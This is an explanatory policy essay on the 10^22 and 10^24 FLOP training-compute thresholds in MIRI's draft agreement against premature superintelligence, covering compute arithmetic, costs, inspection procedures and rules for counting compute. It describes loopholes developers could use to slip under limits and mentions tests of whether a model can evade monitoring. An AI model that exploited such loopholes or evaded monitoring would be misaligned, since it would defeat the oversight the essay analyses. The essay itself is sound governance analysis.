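# Choosing training-compute thresholds for an international AI agreement

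## Training compute and the size of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP

A training-compute threshold is a rule that applies once developers use more than a certain amount of arithmetic to make an AI model. They make ("train") a modern model by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training material well. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The European Union already imposes extra duties for models above a certain count. Some researchers want an international agreement to ban the largest training runs. They expect that ever larger runs would otherwise lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it.

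The most detailed draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP, the monitored threshold. MIRI calls these numbers its current best guess and expects negotiators to revisit them. Their size is easier to grasp and debate when they are converted into example models, machine-hours and costs.

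### What a FLOP count measures

One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A count of FLOP is a total, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a speed. People often confuse the two, and Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, recommends using "FLOP" for the quantity and "FLOP/s" for the performance of a chip. The thresholds in the MIRI draft are totals, so a slow computer that runs for a long time can exceed the same limit as a fast one that runs briefly.

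Developers use more compute to train better models. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and guesses each token from the ones before it. After each batch of guesses, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, in the direction that would have made the guesses better. A developer can improve the result by using more parameters, which can hold finer patterns, or more text, and both require more arithmetic. The average error of the guesses, called the loss, falls as the amount of arithmetic grows, smoothly enough that companies forecast a big model's loss from small trial runs. Researchers call these curves scaling laws. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, includes a plot of 231 language models in which the larger runs reach lower losses.

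Lower loss matters to treaty negotiators because new abilities have come with it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reviews the record of his company's models. At a loss of about 0.99 on the company's test text, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning, and models below 0.8 have shown what he calls transformative capabilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these losses. Loss can therefore be predicted fairly well from training compute, but the loss at which a particular dangerous ability appears can mostly be identified only in hindsight.

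### The size of model each level buys

A simple approximation links the FLOP total to the model:

C ≈ 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more.

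To get a model size out of a FLOP total, one has to assume something about how much text goes with each parameter. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that a fixed budget goes furthest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Putting D = 20N into the formula gives

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N ≈ √(C / 120)

For the monitored threshold, 10^22 / 120 is about 8.3 × 10^19, and its square root is 9.1 × 10^9, which gives a model of about 9 billion parameters trained on about 180 billion tokens. For the strict threshold, 10^24 / 120 is about 8.3 × 10^21, and its square root is 9.1 × 10^10, which gives 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. The model is only ten times larger with a hundred times the compute because the amount of training text must also grow tenfold.

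Developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model costs less to run for customers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 37 billion active parameters, which gives 400 tokens per active parameter. At the same ratio, 10^24 FLOP would train a model with about 20 billion active parameters on 8 trillion tokens.

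V3 has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. It has 671 billion parameters in total, but N in the formula counts only the 37 billion that are active for each token. A cap of 10^24 FLOP therefore limits the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, and sets no fixed limit on a model's total size.

### Chip-hours and dollars

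The usual unit of AI hardware is the H100, a chip from the American company NVIDIA, which performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. If each chip sustains an effective 10^15 FLOP/s during training, the conversion is one division:

- 10^22 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^7 seconds, or about 2,800 chip-hours
- 10^24 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^9 seconds, or about 280,000 chip-hours

At the end of November 2026, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, a run at the monitored threshold would cost about $8,200 and one at the strict threshold about $820,000. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. Across that range, a run at the strict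 threshold would cost between $760,000 and $980,000. MIRI's own estimate, by Scher and colleagues, is around a million dollars, based on October 2025 prices and newer B200 chips running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

Chips run slower in real training than in these calculations because they lose time moving data between processors. The DeepSeek report can be used to estimate the difference. Training on each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours on H800s, a variant of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. By the 6ND formula, training 37 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens takes 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, so each chip achieved about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a third of the round figure of 10^15. At that rate, reaching the monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP takes about 8,100 chip-hours and costs about $24,000. The strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP takes about 810,000 chip-hours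 and costs about $2.4 million. These costs exclude salaries, data and failed attempts before a successful run.

Heim expected the cost of a given amount of compute to keep falling as hardware improved, and over the long run it has. But H100 rental rates rose about 35% in 2026, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The order-of-magnitude estimates should still hold, with a determined individual able to pay for a run at 10^22 FLOP and a small company for one at 10^24.

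### Where existing models fall

Anyone can calculate the training compute of a model whose developer publishes N and D. For other models there are outside estimates, many of them from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models. Its *Large-Scale AI Models* puts OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, at roughly 10^23 FLOP. In 2024, most of the large downloadable models with known compute were between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, within the band the agreement would monitor. Experiments that never become products can also fall within this band. The DeepSeek-V3 report lists small trial models with 2.4 billion active parameters and 1.33 trillion training tokens. Training one takes about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly double the 10^22 threshold for monitoring.

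Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek built its successor, R1, by training V3 further to reason. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The two figures are consistent, since Erben and colleagues report that about a fifth of R1's compute went into the further training.

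*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) suggests that the strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP is not far below the frontier. The smaller of the two models it describes, V4-Flash, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. Its initial training therefore took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only two and a half times the threshold and less than V3 needed two years earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4-Flash with a large budget for thinking roughly equals GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, leading American models of late 2025, on reasoning tasks. It does worse than the larger V4 model on factual knowledge and the hardest multi-step work.

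Compute estimates are less certain for the largest models. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first above 10^26 FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

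In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some of them much less. Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there added that "most" leaves room for the very largest Claude models to exceed it. Outside estimates for other closed models may also be too high.

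| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the strict threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trial model | 1.9 × 10^22 | 0.02 | 6ND, from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| GPT-3 | roughly 10^23 | 0.1 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 | 6ND, from *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 | 6ND, from *Reasoning Beyond Limits* and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
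| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 | MIRI |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10^24 | 5 | MIRI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 9.7 | 6ND, from *DeepSeek-V4* |
| GPT-4 | above 10^25 | more than 10 | Epoch AI |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | below 10^26 | less than 100 | Kaplan |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 | Epoch AI |

### Why limit compute and not capability

Negotiators care about what a model can do, and MIRI agrees that a limit on capability would be ideal. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and once a dangerous one exists it may be impossible to contain. Training compute can be known in advance, because a developer has to choose N and D and book the chips before starting. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers know one to three weeks before the main training run begins that it will cross a given threshold. A developer could also easily exceed a capability limit by accident,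 which is hard to do with a FLOP limit.

Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. Heim points out that a company renting out chips can see how much computing a customer uses without seeing the data or the design of the model. Inspectors can then calculate the total in two ways, from parameters and tokens or from chips and hours, and compare the results. If DeepSeek had declared the same chip-hours for V3 but a tenth of the tokens, those figures would have implied that its chips ran at about 3% of their top speed, which is low enough that an inspector would ask for an explanation.

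Another argument for compute thresholds is that training cost rises with compute. Ten times the compute costs about ten times as much, so a limit affects only rich developers. Heim made this argument about thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. It is weaker at 10^24 and very weak at 10^22, where training costs about as much as a used car.

Training compute is only a rough guide to capability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has eleven times the active parameters of DeepSeek-V3, so it needs about eleven times the arithmetic for each token of training, yet V3's base version beat it on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. Better methods keep lowering the FLOP needed for a given ability. Erben and colleagues add that compute predicts average performance over many tasks much better than performance on any single one. This makes compute a weaker guide when the worry is a single ability, such as designing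 a pathogen.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, further weakens the link between loss and capability. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models on loss and an index of capability. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss after their initial training, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A FLOP limit does somewhat better because it can include the compute used for reinforcement learning, though what should count towards the total is disputed.

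Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmarks on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. That seems sensible for a company pacing itself, but most of these checks would come late for states that do not trust each other and fear the finished model itself.

A more serious objection is that MIRI's prohibition at 10^24 FLOP relies on compute alone, with no further assessment of the individual model. Heim would use a compute threshold to trigger a closer look at a model, and Erben and colleagues would use one to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day, rather than to follow a fixed level of capability over the years. In both schemes, a second step can correct the errors of a rough proxy. MIRI answers that its agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, which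 should keep the link between compute and capability more stable than it is today. It concedes that the prohibition is still a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce ASI with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins.

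## How a monitored level and a strict level work together

MIRI's draft includes the closer inspection of individual models that Heim recommends, but below the ban's threshold. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors read the code, examine the data and can test the model. The ban depends on this inspection because a limit of 10^24 FLOP stays safe only as long as nobody finds much better ways of using that much compute.

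### The procedure in Article IV

Article IV of the draft, which covers AI training, binds governments. Each member promises not to exceed the limits and not to let anyone on its territory exceed them, so a company's government files the report on the company's training run. The report goes to the agreement's technical staff, the Coalition Technical Body, which answers to an Executive Council whose only members at first are the United States and China.

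Nobody has to report a run below 10^22 FLOP or ask permission for it. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, Scher and colleagues prescribe these steps:

1. Before training starts, the government submits all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. The Technical Body's staff examine the data under supervision, and a log records their access. They can refuse the run if the developer holds data back.
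2. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes.
3. The Technical Body agrees in advance to a set of small changes that the developer may make during training. It must hear about each one when the developer makes it.
4. During training, the Technical Body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's parameters at a given moment. It can also ask for the finished model.
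5. If the monitoring turns up worrying abilities or behaviour, the Technical Body can order a pause. The order can cover one run or a whole class of runs, and it lasts until the Technical Body thinks it safe to continue.

The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, with exemptions for specific uses such as medical technology. It limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP.

An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was easier on developers. It has the same two levels, but an international agency reviews the reports, and if it doesn't answer within 30 days, that counts as approval. The agency can take longer if it gives notice, and governments can appeal against excessive delay. In the November 2025 draft, developers have to wait for approval, and the inspectors have no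 deadline for giving it.

As a result, either the United States or China could block any medium-sized training run in the world by not signing. A third country could complain only to the Executive Council, where the same two governments decide by consensus. Two powers that do not trust each other would probably not reach an agreement unless each had a veto. But an Indian or Brazilian company would see this as needing a licence from two foreign competitors.

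### The list of approved techniques

The draft's AI Technique Whitelist covers nearly everything that goes into making a model, including the model's internal design, the rule for adjusting parameters after each batch, the methods for choosing or generating training data, and the ways of dividing work among chips. Developers may use only the methods on the list, so a new method is prohibited until the Technical Body adds it.

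MIRI expects the list of allowed methods to include those that existed before the agreement. Because the agreement limits research, a newer method in a monitored run would be evidence that somebody had broken those limits. Inspectors should be able to spot a new model design by reading the code. Better data seems harder to detect, since the developer could have prepared it long before the inspectors arrived.

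AI companies keep many of their best methods secret, but to use an unpublished method above 10^22 FLOP, a company would have to disclose it so that the Technical Body could list it. The draft doesn't say who may read the list. Inspectors are not allowed to remove data or storage devices, but they can remember what they read. The Technical Body would also pass information about declared runs to the US and Chinese governments. In the earlier version, the agency would have shared such information only if it found a violation.

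### Three imagined runs

A student who trains a 6.5-billion-parameter model on 130 billion tokens uses about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. This takes just under four days on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft allows outside monitored facilities. The student can start immediately and doesn't have to report the run to anyone. If the student rents chips in a big data centre, inspectors there will already be checking for prohibited runs, but the student still needs no approval. Using a forbidden new training method would break the research rules even in a run this small, though probably nobody would notice.

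Suppose a translation company wants to train a model with 20 billion parameters on 410 billion tokens. That takes 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or between $40,000 and $120,000 of chip time at the November 2026 rental price, depending on how efficiently the chips run. The company's government submits the code, the data and the estimate. The inspectors find that the code adjusts parameters by a rule published after the agreement began, so they refuse to approve the run. The company goes back to an older rule, and both sides sign. Halfway through, the Technical Body asks for a checkpoint and finds nothing alarming, so the run continues. Training takes between two and seven days on 256 H100s, so the paperwork could easily take longer than the run.

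Suppose a start-up plans to train a chatbot with 130 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens. Training would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than DeepSeek used for V3, but inspectors cannot approve a run that large. The start-up can shrink the run to below 10^24 FLOP and apply for approval, or build its product on an existing model.

The start-up could train the chatbot anyway, on 1,000 undeclared H100s, in a little over three weeks. A government that discovers such a run must stop and report it. Under the draft's definitions, the coalition then assumes that the start-up was trying to build superintelligence, even if the chatbot is ordinary. The Executive Council can demand that the country give up AI chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which as a last resort include cyberattacks and military strikes on the hardware. Because a FLOP count can trigger such severe penalties,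 the choice of threshold matters a great deal.

### Models from before the agreement

The strict threshold applies only to new training. MIRI would let people keep using models trained before the agreement, including those that took more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that there were between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so a ban on using them would not work.

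The most capable AI in use would therefore be whatever existed when the agreement took effect, and new general-purpose models would mostly be weaker. MIRI intends this as a precaution, because it expects the unacceptable level of capability to be somewhat above the existing frontier but does not know how far.

This works only if the old models are safe to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that using existing models did not obviously seem enough to bring superintelligence much closer. They add that once running a model is enough to cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research, the agreement would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive measures. Models have improved a good deal since then, so an agreement that took effect in 2027 would leave much stronger models in circulation than the ones they judged, and the strict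 threshold would not restrict their use.

### What each level is for

The strict threshold limits what new models can do, as long as training methods and data stay the same. It doesn't require rivals to agree on what counts as dangerous, which would be hard.

The monitored threshold is meant to be high enough to leave ordinary people alone. According to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement, the chosen levels exclude most household and personal use. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so a hobbyist is unlikely to get there by accident. They also observe that models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless.

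MIRI accepts a gamble on the monitored threshold as well as on the strict one. Nobody checks for forbidden techniques below 10^22 FLOP, so someone could secretly discover one and use it there unobserved. The draft relies on such discoveries not being good enough to produce superintelligence with 10^22 FLOP.

Above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors can notice forbidden progress by finding an unlisted technique in the code or by finding that a model performs better than expected. Scaling laws hold only for fixed methods and fixed data, so MIRI does not trust them to forecast AI progress today. It thinks they might give solid predictions if an agreement stopped improvements in both, in which case a model that beat the prediction would be a warning of forbidden progress.

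Suppose the translation company's model, trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, reaches a loss that the approved methods normally need 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to reach. This would mean someone has found a threefold improvement in training efficiency, equal to about a year of progress at the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite. The Technical Body could look for the source. It would also have a reason to propose lower limits, since the same improvement could make a run just under 10^24 FLOP as effective as a run at 3 × 10^24 FLOP was before. Article XIII of the draft allows the Technical Body to test models from declared runs for this purpose.

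A deliberate cheat would not use a secret technique in a run that American and Chinese inspectors are about to examine. A government laboratory with a better algorithm would stay below 10^22 FLOP or hide its chips, and MIRI concedes that large covert clusters would remain a problem. Scher and colleagues claim only that monitoring would keep the Technical Body "(somewhat) up to date". Monitoring is most likely to detect progress that has already spread, such as a trick that passes between engineers until an honest company uses it without knowing where it came from. Detecting such progress is still useful because it would raise the capability of everyone's models at once. Monitoring also makes cheating harder, since anyone who wants to use a secret method at scale has to build a hidden cluster, which intelligence agencies can search for.

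MIRI calls its numbers guesses and is less attached to them than to the division of labour between the two levels. Scher and colleagues suspect that a real agreement would leave such details out of its main text, much as nuclear inspectors agree on the details of inspections with each country separately, outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They kept the numbers in the draft to make it concrete. The May 2026 summary still has 10^22 and 10^24, although MIRI expects a given amount of compute to produce more capability every year. This suggests that the numbers are placeholders more than carefully chosen settings for late 2026.

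### Comparison with simpler designs

The MIRI draft is unusually demanding. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them require an authority to approve a training run beforehand. Three have inspectors rerun the computations that a data centre has declared, to confirm that the chips really did that work. Only the MIRI draft includes both, so it is fair to ask whether a simpler rule would do. The three imagined runs would fare as follows:

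| Design | Student, 5 × 10^21 FLOP | Translation company, 5 × 10^22 FLOP | Start-up, 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Free | Needs approval, with monitoring | Banned |
| Ban above 10^24 only | Free | Free | Banned |
| Ban above 10^22 only | Free | Banned | Banned |
| Reporting above 10^22, no ban | Free | Must report | Must report |

**A single ban at 10^24** is the simplest way to stop the largest runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this type of ban its main provision and leaves the level to negotiation. The translation company could train without foreign inspectors reading its data, and the coalition would need far fewer staff.

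Without the monitored level, the coalition would lose track of how much capability each FLOP produces. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a pause that also relies on a compute threshold. They concede that better methods would soon make any fixed threshold out of date, and they point out that experts with the power to change it would still need to know where to set it. Tests on models from the monitored band would give those experts evidence for that decision. Without these tests, the first clear sign of a big improvement in methods might be a dangerous model that somebody had legally trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

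**A single ban at 10^22 FLOP** would add a further factor of 100 to the safety margin. It would also simplify inspections, because any training run above the limit would be a violation and nobody would have to judge the code. But it would ban much harmless work, including any new model trained with as much compute as GPT-3, from 2020, and the small trial models that DeepSeek trained while developing V3. The coalition would have no lawful runs above the limit to learn from, though it could still test smaller models and extrapolate.

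A ban at 10^22 FLOP is also much harder to enforce. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes secret violations of the strict threshold impractical, but they would reach 10^22 in a week. To make 10^22 take two years, the coalition would have to cut the allowance to about a sixth of one H100. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the rule would apply to computers in people's homes. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could also go undetected under the two-level design, but they would evade an inspection rather than violate the ban.

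Existing law mostly imposes a reporting duty with no ban. In the European Union, according to Heim, the developer of a model that passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report incidents and take precautions, but may carry on. Regulators take the developer's own FLOP figure on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that neither the EU nor the United States, under its former executive order on AI, set up an independent technical check on these reports. An international agreement could use inspectors to check them, but if it only required reporting, the coalition would know about the start-up's run and still have no right to stop it.

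The argument for requiring only reporting is that a FLOP count is too crude to justify a ban. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions, since compute is an even poorer guide to risk than capability is. MIRI's draft is consistent with this advice in the monitored band, where compute only triggers an inspection, but not above 10^24 FLOP, where compute alone triggers a ban.

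MIRI is right to ignore it only if a mistake cannot be undone. If developers could reliably recognise a dangerous model after training and contain it, reporting and testing would be enough, and the ban would stop many useful models for little gain. A government that doubts that they can, and takes the extinction risk seriously, has good reason to prefer the ban, even though most of the runs it stops would have been harmless.

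Scher and colleagues see reporting as a useful earlier step. In the staged plan at the end of their paper, the United States and China first notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most consequential AI systems. They negotiate the ban in the next stage. This would give both governments some practice in checking each other's figures before either had to give up a training run.

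## What counts toward the limit

Before two governments can check each other's FLOP figures, they have to agree on which computing to count. The final training run is only part of the computing behind a model. Its developer may also have trained dozens of small trial models, generated text for the model to learn from, or copied the answers of a larger model that took far more computing to train. Depending on which of these count, the total for the same small model can be 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which inspectors could approve under the MIRI draft, or more than 5 × 10^24, which the draft bans.

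The most detailed official rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which companies use to determine whether a model has passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In principle, developers must count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exceptions. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues covers the subject much more briefly. It defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play, and leaves most borderline cases open.

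### Number formats and measurement error

Chips can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or fewer bits. Shorter numbers are less exact, but halving the length roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

Scher and colleagues count the total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. They give no conversion rate, but the obvious one is proportional to bit length, so an 8-bit operation equals half a 16-bit one. A run of 2 × 10^24 8-bit operations would then be equivalent to 10^24 16-bit operations, but it counts as 2 × 10^24 and exceeds the limit. If only 16-bit equivalents counted, developers could fit twice as many operations under the limit by switching to 8-bit arithmetic, and four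 times as many with 4-bit. The European Commission counts all operations equally. The two rules differ only for formats longer than 16 bits, which developers mostly avoid because they are slow.

Some experimental models use about one bit per parameter and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that for these models the 6 in the 6ND formula could fall to about 0.16, which would allow 38 times as much training under the same limit. But they derive the 0.16 from energy use, and a count of total operations still includes the additions.

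Even with an agreed format, nobody can measure a run's compute exactly. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. Erben and colleagues found that estimates based on chips and estimates based on parameters differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Errors of this size are tolerable when the estimate only determines who has to file a report. Under a ban, a developer who declares 9 × 10^23 FLOP with a 30% error could actually be at 1.2 × 10^24, so inspectors would have to settle on one method or refuse runs close to the limit.

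### Failed experiments and combined models

Rules and proposals differ on whether a developer's experiments count toward a compute limit. The small trial models that DeepSeek trained while developing V3 took about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP each, so 53 of them would use as much compute as the largest run the MIRI draft allows. The European Commission does not count experiments that improve a model only through the lessons people learn from them. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, which proposes international caps on AI compute, also excludes trial models that people have judged and discarded. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the compute used to develop the final system. They expect companies to exploit any narrower rule by moving work into the categories that don't count.

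The narrower rule seems better for a ban, because a discarded model's parameters are not in the final product and the MIRI draft restricts research by other means. But the draft's definition of a training run includes large-scale hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many models to find the best settings. The fifty-three trial models could therefore count as separate lawful runs or as one illegal run, and the draft has no rule for deciding which.

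Developers can also combine finished models. Suppose a company trains ten models with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. For practicality, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest part, which gives 9 × 10^23 FLOP and keeps the company within the limit. The European Commission counts the sum, which is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Erben and colleagues concede that their rule could help developers hide FLOP, but they see no evidence of this becoming common. Developers would have a much stronger incentive to hide FLOP under a ban than under a reporting duty, so counting the sum is safer for a treaty.

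### Reinforcement learning and generated data

Much of the computing in reinforcement learning can go into the model's attempts at a task, before the training software changes any parameters. AlphaGo Zero, a program from 2017 that learned Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and learning from it took 10^11. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computing. Erben and colleagues count both, because the program generated the games for its own training and the games would be of little use to another model. Scher and colleagues list self-play in their definition, so they presumably count both too.

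The gap is smaller for language models but still matters. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10, and must count the compute used to generate all 100. If a model generates its own training data and the developer keeps a tenth of it, each kept token takes about 20 FLOP per parameter to generate and 6 to train on. A developer who left out the compute for generation would report less than a quarter of the total.

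The Commission exempts synthetic (machine-generated) data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. This lets a developer publish a synthetic dataset and then train on it without counting the compute used to generate it. Casper and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by counting any data the developer released in roughly the six months before the project began. Erben and colleagues prefer to exclude all reusable synthetic data, although they acknowledge that the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the things to count.

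The MIRI definition doesn't mention data that a developer generates before the run starts. Inspectors would see the data, but if it contained a trillion tokens of text, they couldn't tell whether the developer had generated and discarded trillions more.

### Distillation from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. This takes less computing than training the student to learn the same things from ordinary text. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate the saving at up to tenfold. That looks like the upper end. In one direct comparison they show, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less computing, a 2.5-fold saving. Several of their other examples show only that the student was much smaller than its teacher, not that it performed as well.

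The European Commission counts the computing a teacher uses to write private training data but leaves out the computing that went into training the teacher. Casper and colleagues would include the teacher's training unless the teacher was already openly available. They point to DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from R1 although its widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out R1's training. (R1 was in turn a further-trained V3, so an accountant would have to take care not to count the shared part twice.)

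Aguirre goes furthest, counting every computation that could have affected the model, including the training of any other model that supplied data. He stops tracing back only where a human has significantly changed the input. This closes the loophole, but he proposed it with a cap of 10^27 FLOP. With a cap of 10^24, the rule would be far too broad, because plenty of text on the internet now comes from chatbots that took more than that to train. On a strict reading, almost any new language model would break the limit.

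How much distillation matters depends on whether student models can become more capable than their teachers. The MIRI draft lets people keep using old models, so a student that only matches an old model adds no capability, though it is cheaper to run. But Pistillo and Villalobos describe an experiment with kickstarting, a related method in which trained agents teach a new one. The student reached the level of an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps, and its final performance was 42% higher. If language models can do the same, students of the old frontier models could surpass them with less than 10^24 FLOP.

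Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the threshold tenfold for any "student" model that a developer distills from a "teacher" model. Under the MIRI draft, the limit for students would then be 10^23 FLOP. This seems more practical than Aguirre's rule, because inspectors would only have to establish that the developer used a teacher, not how much compute went into the teacher.

### One model under several rules

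Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. People wrote 14 trillion of them, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rest. To get that last trillion, the developer had R1 write 10 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth. Three amounts of computing could count:

- training the model: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- running R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, to write the text: 2 × (37 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP
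- training R1 in the first place: about 4 × 10^24 FLOP

| Counting rule | Total (FLOP) | Strict threshold of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model only | 7.2 × 10^23 | Below |
| European Commission, if R1's text is public | 7.2 × 10^23 | Below |
| European Commission, if R1's text is private | 1.5 × 10^24 | Above |
| Casper and colleagues | 1.5 × 10^24 | Above |
| Aguirre | 5.5 × 10^24 | Above |

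Casper and colleagues leave out the compute used to train R1 here only because anyone can download R1. If the teacher were the developer's own secret model, their total would match Aguirre's. Under the Commission's rule, the developer could bring the run back below the limit by putting the text R1 generated online before training, without changing the finished model.

### Further training of existing models

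Anyone can download many of the models that predate the agreement, so the MIRI draft limits only their further training, to 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues treat any training of such a model as post-training, so a developer should not be able to add layers to DeepSeek-V3, call the result a new model and use the 10^24 FLOP allowed for new models.

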